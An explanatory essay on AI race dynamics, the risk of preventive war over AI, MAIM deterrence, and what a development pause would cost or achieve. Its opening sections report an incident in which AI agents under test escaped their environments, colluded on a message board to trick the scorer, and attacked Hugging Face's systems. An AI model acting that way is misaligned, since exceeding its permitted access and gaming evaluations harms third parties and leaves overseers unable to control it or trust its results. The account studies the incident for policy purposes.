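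In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got out of their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the incident for METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company did not cover whether its safeguards had been adequate.

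No human told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several causes, including training that had sometimes rewarded cheating. The test also contained 198 tasks that none of the company's models had solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible.

OpenAI had better precautions available. The model responsible for most of the attack was for internal research only, and the company ran it with reduced safeguards to measure what its models could do. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it uses for public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. The company had also missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one team noticed agents using the message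 board in May, and that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the test.

The published accounts don't establish that pressure from rivals caused this behaviour. A company cutting corners to stay ahead might act this way, but so might a large organisation in which one team doesn't know what another has seen. Afterwards OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs and the release of its next model, Astra, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done.

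In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns against treating the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at his own company, and Axios reports that Meta had one too. He wants every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to it. The damage was small, but he thinks more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is speculative, but the case for treating the problem as industry-wide is stronger, because several companies using their own models and procedures ran into it within months.

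### Have companies cut testing to keep up?

The most direct evidence comes from people who worked on OpenAI's tests. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI announced the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that, because of pressure to keep up with competitors, OpenAI now gave testers days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

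That same month OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to relax requirements only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

These examples concern American rivals, but at least one case involves China. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", though he didn't say it would test them less. All of this evidence is about a single company, and much of it comes from anonymous sources, so it doesn't establish how common the practice is.

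American labs would face much of the same pressure without China. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were preparing to go public in September 2026, and AI stocks fell when their leaders called for a slowdown.

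The American labs are close together in capability but probably don't hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's win. China is further behind, but the enmity is greater. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety depends on its margin divided by enmity, so either rivalry could be more dangerous. The two rivalries need different remedies, because Congress could require every American lab to take the same precautions, so that none lost ground to another, but it can't do this for Chinese labs. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of falling behind competitors. Competition with China may therefore reduce precautions at American labs mainly by giving politicians a reason not to require them.

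### What would safety rules cost?

That reason depends on the claim that rules would shrink America's lead substantially. Scott Alexander tried to quantify the loss in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). He looked at bills in California and New York and a federal proposal. They would mostly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

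Alexander started with the budgets of two non-profits that already do such tests, which he put at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million. Training a model like GPT-6 might cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI labs told him that most of the added cost would come from delay, staff and complexity, and suggested a total of 1%. He added another 1% for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

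He assumed that America had ten times as much compute as China. If rules made training 2% more expensive, an American lab could still train a model about 9.8 times (10/1.02) as large as China's best. He also thought a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years, which implies that the 2% increase would set America back three to six days. Selling advanced chips to China would matter far more, since by the estimates he cited it could cut America's advantage to about twofold.

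The rules might even help America compete. Requiring companies to protect their models from theft would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them, and tracking chips would make the chips harder to smuggle. A rule that is cheap to follow and prevents a disaster could also prevent the much harsher rule that would come after one.

These are rough figures from a supporter of safety rules, and they rely on informal conversations with lab employees. But even if the true cost were five times as high, a 10% increase would amount to two to four weeks on Alexander's scale. He excludes laws that burden the users of AI, such as Colorado's 2024 act, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses to check for discrimination every year. Such laws could slow the adoption of AI across the economy, an area in which China is already strong.

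A more serious objection is that such light rules may not make AI much safer. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test of hacking ability, a kind of test these bills would require. To prevent another attack, labs would have to take precautions while training and testing their models, well before release. If a lab had to spend two weeks checking each new model before using it to help build the next, and work stopped during the checks, five models could take up ten weeks, or about a third of a seven-month lead. The same delay would mean more lost progress if AI research were accelerating.

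Precautions could set developers back by far more than 2%, as Amodei's proposal shows. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. A year is longer than America's lead in models, so if only American labs slowed down that much, China could catch up unless its progress depends heavily on theirs.

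## Could racing lead to war?

A government that expects to lose the race can steal the leader's technology or attack the data centres, chip factories and power stations that support it. The leader can use the same methods to stop a rival from catching up. Even if neither country plans an attack, either may misread the other badly enough to start a fight.

### Why AI worsens the security dilemma

A security dilemma can lead to war even if neither side wants it. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI often meets the second condition. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own computers or break into another country's, and outsiders can't tell which the government intends.

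AI capability is also hard to measure. Cold War satellites could photograph missile silos and bombers, but satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a system for the army. Tests of AI models are imprecise too, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues add that a secret cyberattack could compromise one side's forces without its knowledge, and both sides might then enter a confrontation expecting to win.

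Private companies make a country's intentions harder to read. In a 2025 RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps warns that a company's decision could cause an escalation no government intended (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). For example, if OpenAI doubled its largest training run to get ahead of Google, Beijing might mistake this for a move by Washington.

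The two governments have at least begun to talk. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington security think tank.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons for a rival to attack. They think the case for a race to superintelligence needs two assumptions:

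1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. States understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

There is nothing to win by racing if the first assumption is false. If the second is false, China has no motive to race, so the United States has no rival to beat. Katzke and Futerman ask what else would follow if both assumptions were true, without defending either.

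Superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, and only if it overcame nuclear deterrence. An American project that could do both would threaten the weapons China relies on for its survival. An all-out nuclear attack on the United States would be suicidal, but Chinese leaders might hope that a smaller attack, perhaps on data centres with cyber weapons or conventional missiles, would not escalate. They would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterwards they would have no deterrent.

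Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size would use enough electricity and chips to be noticed, and spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. Or China might think its chance of winning was good enough that it didn't need to attack. That would require a very close race, in which the United States had no time for safety.

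The risk of war is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which America builds a large lead and then gives up part of it to work on safety. A larger lead gives China more reason to attack. Better security at American labs has a similar drawback. As long as Chinese spies can copy the leading models, China can keep pace without using force. Stopping them would lengthen the American lead but take away China's main alternative to an attack.

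The same assumptions imply two further dangers, even if nobody attacks. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a sudden leap in capability would give them very little time to adapt their controls. If they kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have a decisive advantage over other Americans too, and the secrecy of a race would make their power harder to check.

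Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race as evidence that states might attack. Players who fell behind in the game regularly turned to military action. This is weak evidence, because players risk nothing by starting a war.

### What if the advantage is uncertain or gradual?

Many supporters of racing think only that superintelligence might be decisive. The danger of war then depends on how risky an attack would be.

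Suppose Chinese leaders think that an American project, if they leave it alone, has a probability p of putting China at America's mercy. An attack has a probability w of starting a nuclear war, which they consider just as bad. If there is no nuclear war, the attack stops the project with probability s. The chance of disaster is p if they wait and w + (1 − w)(1 − s)p if they attack. Attacking is therefore the better choice when p is greater than w/(w + s − ws). Some invented figures show how much the kind of attack matters:

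| Attack | Chance of stopping the project (s) | Chance of nuclear war (w) | Worth it if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles against a few large data centres | 50% | 20% | 33% |
| Missiles against many scattered data centres | 20% | 20% | 56% |
| Covert cyberattack | 20% | 1% | 5% |

A 10% chance that superintelligence is decisive might be enough to justify racing, but in this example it wouldn't justify firing missiles. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore a weaker prediction of open war when the advantage is uncertain. But a 10% chance would be more than enough to justify a cyberattack, and the victim might retaliate.

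A gradual advantage also weakens the argument. If other countries can keep up, no one gains a decisive advantage, so countries have little reason to race or attack. If the leader slowly pulls away, the others have more time to act but no obvious moment to do so. Katzke and Futerman think a slow pull-away is unlikely because the losing countries would foresee this and either intervene or copy the leader. They also say that a general effort to keep America ahead in technology, unlike a race to superintelligence, doesn't lead to the same trap.

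In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields. If he is right, neither country would face a single moment when it had to strike or surrender. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, which is some evidence against a slow transition, but an uneven one is still plausible. Mazarr concedes that leaders' beliefs will matter at least as much as the reality. A government that expected a sudden leap might attack even if none was coming.

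### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want states to deter each other from racing by threatening attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. As Mazarr explains it, a state that tried to monopolise superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly corrupting its training runs and go as far as destroying data centres. If every state expected this, none would try. States would also threaten a rival that seemed about to lose control of its AI.

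The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model to show why this deterrence doesn't apply to a race for AGI. Suppose a state loses I by launching a nuclear first strike, which succeeds with probability π. The state gains V if the strike succeeds and loses D to retaliation if it fails. The strike is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, so worse retaliation makes a strike less attractive. In the paper's model of the AGI race, D has no such effect. A state that waits is no safer from an AI disaster, because its rival may cause one anyway. The loser of the race can't retaliate either, but MAIM would restore a penalty for racing.

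Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in mutual deterrence because it slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. Slowing down could be valuable if a catastrophe seemed near, but they don't think deterrence could stop AI progress permanently.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that the threat is credible. They think neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks would be less dangerous, but a lab could restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them.

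It would also be hard to know when to act. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but no particular training run marks the arrival of superintelligence. An early attack might start a war over an ordinary product, while a late one might fail because the target's AI was already good enough to block it. A state developing superintelligence might therefore rush to finish before anyone could stop it. False alarms would also be likely. If an intelligence agency had a 2% chance each month of mistaking normal work for a bid for dominance, it would have about a 70% chance of doing so at least once in five years.

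In the RAND collection that includes Kreps's chapter, Karl Mueller points out that the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish. A lab might also suspect China of sabotage when its training run failed for ordinary reasons.

MAIM works only while data centres remain vulnerable, but RAND researchers recommend scattered, fortified data centres with spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve little. If labs became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only remaining threat, a situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable. Mazarr objects that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the official policy.

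He proposes instead that America and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. America would also watch Chinese progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and public services to withstand attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first, and aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. Resilience makes an attack less tempting, but it does much less to stop a developer from losing control of a very capable AI.

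### How likely is a preventive attack?

In the RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from gaining one. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same conclusions.

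Katzke and Futerman worry mostly that the country that is behind might start a war, but Burdette and Demelash's comparison suggests more concern about the leader. A country that already has AGI knows what AGI can do and may have better weapons because of it, while a country without it would be going to war over a forecast of what AGI could do. If America won the race, it would therefore have to decide whether to let China catch up a few months later.

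A CNAS report recommends that American officials rehearse, in a simulated crisis, how and when they might try to block a Chinese AGI project. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, described the report as a proposal for military strikes and said it had been widely criticised. The report's executive summary doesn't recommend strikes, but Chinese officials could easily read the report the same way.

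Burdette and Demelash's framework, as Jack Clark (2025) quotes it from the final report in *Import AI 430*, has four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway. The potential losses are the main reason to doubt that racing would lead to an attack, since America and China both have nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before China's first nuclear test, and decided against it.

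Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. They also think politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But in the Cuban missile crisis the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles removed, and a government might accept a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

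The risk therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government during an AGI crisis. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Clark sees a dilemma, because teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to use force. People on both sides of the debate could have this unintended effect, since they spend much of their time trying to convince governments that superintelligence is near.

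Chinese leaders may be harder to convince that superintelligence is coming. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will watch American projects closely and argues that American labs are too insecure to prevent it. But it notes that a larger share of influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Their doubt makes an attack less likely for now, but it could fade quickly if AI research keeps accelerating.

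### Taiwan and nuclear launch decisions

A war could also start over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If China blockaded the island, American labs would keep the chips they had but get far fewer new ones. If their compute would otherwise have doubled every year, two years without new chips would leave them with a quarter of the compute they had planned.

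A blockade would also hurt Chinese companies that depend on Taiwanese chips. But American export controls already keep many of the best AI chips from China, so China has less to lose. The controls may slow Chinese AI, but they may also weaken one of Beijing's reasons to leave Taiwan's factories alone. The loss of chips probably matters little compared with the enormous damage a war would do, unless Chinese leaders come to believe that those chips will soon decide who dominates the world. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make it more likely that a crisis over Taiwan would turn into war.

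Racing could also make a nuclear crisis harder to control. A government that fears a disarming attack may want to launch its missiles faster, and AI can process warnings much faster than people. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the leadership. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling further behind. Even if Fearon is right to doubt that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, fear of a first strike could still make a government quicker to launch.

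In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. Advanced AI might make that judgement better than a tired officer, but it might also miss something obvious to a person, and an enemy could try to trick it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would be hard to check, and the agreement doesn't stop officers from relying too much on an AI's advice.

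### Three risks at once

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing carries a "triple risk": the United States could lose the race to China, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third could leave no winner. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even rivals have reason to share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

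Fear of losing can make a government accept the other two risks. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which the US government considers as bad as losing control. The government therefore goes ahead, even though losing control could mean human extinction.

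The risk of war can change that decision. Stopping would be safer if going ahead also brought more than an 11% chance of an equally disastrous war. RAND's researchers think war is unlikely, so the risk of war may not outweigh a large risk of Chinese dominance by itself. It matters more when the other risks are nearly equal, but then a slightly higher estimate of the chance of losing control would also change the decision.

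### Could faster development make war less likely?

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through this period quickly, with enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress, might therefore be safer than prolonging it.

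She also thinks AGI could help prevent wars once it exists. In her view, most crises escalate because governments misread each other. An AGI system could simulate how a rival might respond to sanctions or a blockade and warn leaders about effects they had overlooked. She expects governments and companies to build their own systems, rather than rely on one run by the United Nations, and to agree on common ways to test them without giving up their secrets. Even forecasts that only partly agreed would give diplomats a common starting point.

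Kreps acknowledges that these systems could make mistakes, or reinforce a government's misconceptions if leaders treated their output as neutral truth. She also acknowledges that a country that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't, so she proposes building openness gradually, through published test results, records of compute use, hardware inspections and measurements of electricity consumption.

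Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the speed of the race is itself the danger, because it encourages developers to cut corners and would bring so many changes at once that international crises would be likely. He also warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival could soon neutralise its deterrent.

Kreps's case for speed depends on how long the uncertain period would otherwise last. She assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, in which case racing might avoid many years of uncertainty. If AGI is only two years away, racing can shorten the uncertain period by months at most. AGI's arrival might not end the uncertainty either, because governments could still wonder who would reach superintelligence first.

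Racing also gives developers reasons to hide the information that Kreps wants them to share. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of METR's evidence. Kreps's argument therefore supports openness more strongly than speed. It also counts against a pause that nobody could monitor, because each government would have to guess whether the other had stopped.

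## What would a pause do besides gain time?

A pause makes AI safer only if people do something useful while it lasts. Amodei thinks there was little they could have done in 2023. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so he compares slowing down to study them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", so he thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now.

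Amodei (2026) wants to gain that time by pacing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. But his claim about the value of time matters just as much to the case for a pause.

### What would researchers do with the time?

A lot of safety work doesn't need a stronger model. With the models they already have, engineers can correct the training faults behind the Hugging Face attack, improve monitoring and protect model weights. Researchers can study what happens inside those models, and governments can recruit inspectors and write rules.

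Researchers may need more capable AI to solve other problems. For example, a method of supervising AI might fail once people can no longer check the AI's answers, and researchers can't fully test for that on models whose answers people can still check. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate, includes Nora Belrose's argument that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on. She thought theories developed before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have AGI to study: very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. He therefore thinks it would often be best to move quickly to AGI and then pause before deploying it fully.

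This is a problem for Amodei, because if 2023 was too early to pause since later models would teach researchers more, 2026 might be too early for the same reason. But current models can already do damage, so waiting for better ones to study is riskier than it was in 2023.

The economist Li Gan models the choice of date in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model covers the 18 months that the AI Futures Project expects between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. In the model, going through this period at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which is also the AI Futures Project's figure. If a lab stops capability research for the first year and moves that compute to safety research, the chance falls to 15%.

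Now suppose safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, but half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. The best time to pause is then about nine months in. That leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at the start, so pausing too early adds little risk. Pausing too late can be much worse, because three quarters of the risk at full speed comes in the last three months. In the simpler version, a pause after about month 17 even increases the risk, because the lab would keep running a dangerous model and have little development left to make safer.

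These results depend on how much safety research reduces later danger. Gan assumes that a month of it removes 8.3% of all later danger, a rate chosen to fit another of the AI Futures Project's guesses. A year at that rate removes 64%, but a year at a tenth of the rate removes only 10%. As Gan points out, nobody has measured the real rate. Researchers have plenty to study, but Amodei's claim that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk is still an informed guess.

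The essay *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* argues that advocates of slowing AI cannot explain why going slower would lead to more care. A commenter on the essay gives the best reply, that technical progress accumulates even if institutions don't become any wiser. The commenter doubts that even a century of work would be enough, and puts more hope in making people more intelligent. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects biological methods of raising intelligence to take more than a decade, and would rather use the time to have AI do safety research.

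Some people who want to slow AI think Amodei's year or two is much too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that even five years might not be enough.

### Training, deployment and AI that builds AI

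How much time a pause gains depends on which activity it stops. A pause on training usually limits the compute that goes into one model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a critical threshold. Below the threshold, developers could still improve their methods to get more out of the same compute.

A pause on deployment would keep a new model from customers. This would prevent outsiders from misusing it, but the developer could still use it to build the next one. The public would also know less about what the strongest AI can do.

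A pause on using AI to build AI directly targets recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before letting a significantly more capable model help improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because most of the speed of AI progress comes from research, which stopping a single training run hardly affects.

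The effect of a pause also depends on how labs use their compute. In Gan's model, a lab that uses its research compute for safety during a pause learns over four times as fast as one that uses all its compute to serve customers.

### The overhang

Scott Alexander explains in *Pause For Thought* that the sudden jump an overhang allows might be worse than steady progress, because steady progress lets people find and fix faults in fairly simple systems before they have to deal with much more powerful ones.

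Two growth rates determine the size of the jump. Gan cites an estimate that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If both trends continue for two years, training compute grows 16-fold and efficiency eightfold, which together have the same effect as 128 times as much compute.

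Without a pause, a lab that trains a new model every six months gets there in four steps of about 3.4 times each. After a two-year halt, it could try to do it all at once. The rules during the halt make a large difference:

| During the two-year halt | Compute | Efficiency | Jump at the end | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and research continue as before | 16× | 8× | 128× | None |
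| Chip production continues, research at half speed | 16× | 2.8× | 45× | 5 months |
| No new chips, research continues as before | 1× | 8× | 8× | 14 months |
| No new chips, research at half speed | 1× | 2.8× | 2.8× | 19 months |

The last column compares the lab's position with where it would have been without a halt. In the first row, the world gets two years to study today's models, but then gets the models it would have had anyway, with no experience of the ones in between. In the last row, the jump is smaller than one ordinary step.

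A limit on chips might not be enough if AI speeds up research. If research moved twice as fast as before, efficiency would grow 64-fold in two years, and so would the jump, even with no new chips. Partly for this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also restrict some AI research.

The 128-fold jump is probably larger than an actual pause would produce. Companies that couldn't train larger models would have less reason to buy chips, and researchers who could run fewer large experiments would make slower progress. Governments could also end the pause gradually, for example by letting developers double their largest training run every three months. But this would be difficult if a country outside the pause was catching up, because the pausing countries would be under pressure to lift every limit at once.

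A growing stock of chips would also make an agreement easier to break. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but under six months after both sides have complied for two years.

In Gan's model, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab resumes with more compute, moves through the later levels faster and spends less time running dangerous models. This result assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about an overhang think a fast gain is more dangerous because there is less time to notice what is going wrong. The Hugging Face incident slightly supports their view, since OpenAI missed warnings over several weeks.

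### Who would move ahead?

If a pause is voluntary, the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to observe it. If Anthropic alone stopped for half a year, it would probably fall behind OpenAI and Google, which are within a few months of it, and have fewer customers and less influence over the industry. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, notes that a company that paused could put more of its resources into safety research for everyone to use. That would help, but the developers that kept going would still decide how careful to be. A law that applied to every American lab would be better than a voluntary pause.

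Such a law wouldn't apply to China. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Amodei's slowdown would make America lose both the race to superintelligence and the contest over open-weight models. China already leads in open-weight models, and its Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months. Leavy thinks China gains great leverage when developing countries build on its models.

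The argument about open-weight models is weaker than the one about superintelligence. China gained its lead in open-weight models while America was moving at full speed, and a limit on the largest training runs would still let American companies release smaller models. But America could lose its overall lead during a pause. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American frontier development stopped. It might take longer if China relies heavily on copying American models. Either way, an American government that paused alone would have to watch China closely and be ready to resume.

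Smaller developers could also catch up eventually. Carlsmith calculates that if efficiency keeps doubling every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. A pause that limits only compute therefore becomes harder to maintain over time. But Carlsmith thinks a broad coalition could still make one work for at least a few years, which he considers the most valuable years for safety research.

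Research could also move abroad or continue in secret. Belrose predicted that illegal labs would rent hardware in countries outside the pause, and that the least safety-conscious researchers would work remotely for foreign labs. Frontier research would be hard to move or hide on a large scale, because developers need huge data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make. Governments could also forbid data centre owners to serve banned projects. A researcher who moved to a lab without enough chips would get much less done. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement within one country, since governments already ban some research on weapons, but much less optimistic about detecting secret research that another government supports.

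A government might also exempt its own military from the pause. Bostrom warns that this would shift AI towards destructive uses, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. The best remedy is for the pause to cover military projects, but governments would find that very hard to accept without a way to check each other's compliance.

### Would a pause protect today's leaders?

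A pause on training better models would protect the companies that already have the best ones, because no newcomer could overtake them with a superior product. The rules for resuming could also favour them, because large companies can more easily pay for lawyers and audits. In the 2023 debate, Quintin Pope considered concentrated power the biggest threat from AI, and opposed rules that would leave AI to a few supposedly safer corporations.

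A pause would also remove much of the leaders' advantage. Competitors could keep training until they reached the limit. After two years at the present rate of progress, they could match today's best models with an eighth of the compute. The leaders would keep their customers and data centres but would probably face stronger competition on price. So a simple limit on training protects them less than it seems to, while an expensive licence to resume training could protect them a lot.

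Governments could design a slowdown to spread power more widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040, require more transparency from labs, and distribute power among more companies and countries. A longer delay gives governments more time to distribute power, but also gives whoever enforces the delay more time to entrench themselves.

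Carlsmith worries more about the concentration of power at the international level. A national regulator can decide whether AI is safe without building any, just as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aeroplanes without making them. But America and China have no neutral authority that both would trust with their secrets. They might therefore merge their work into one project, or one country might become strong enough to impose a pause on everyone else. Expiry dates and several independent oversight bodies would reduce the danger. Racing concentrates power too, but a pause that needed one all-powerful enforcer would have the same fault.

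A pause might also never end. Matthew Barnett pointed out in the 2023 debate that some temporary bans had become permanent, and that strict regulation had halted nuclear construction for decades. Alexander's stronger claim, that American regulators prevented any nuclear plant from being built between 1975 and 2023, is wrong because dozens of reactors opened in the 1980s. But utilities ordered no new ones for about thirty years after 1978, partly for economic reasons. An expiry date would make a permanent pause less likely, but rivals would then know when the race resumes. A pause that expires unless governments renew it might be a reasonable compromise.

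### What would a year's delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, so many people would die during a delay who could have been saved. He first compares building it now with never building it. If people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 if it is built and they survive, building it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is about 40. If it would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

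Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this support for haste abhorrent. The 97% figure also assumes that people would gamble the years they have for a small chance of many more, which most wouldn't. But the figure has little bearing on a pause, because a pause only postpones superintelligence. Bostrom's own models of timing often favour a delay of months or a few years, and the most important factor in them is how fast the risk falls.

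A rough calculation is enough to see what a year's delay has to achieve. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The number of lives that the delay costs depends on how many deaths AI would prevent in a year:

| Deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk that makes up for them |
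|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62 million | 0.8 percentage points |
| 25% | 16 million | 0.2 points |
| 5% | 3 million | 0.04 points |

The case in the first row is very unlikely in the early years, because doctors would have to test new treatments and get them to billions of people. Existing AI would also remain available. City Journal argued in 2023 that a pause couldn't prevent disruption because people were nowhere near using the full potential of existing models. That unused potential includes benefits too, so medical research with current AI could continue during a pause on training.

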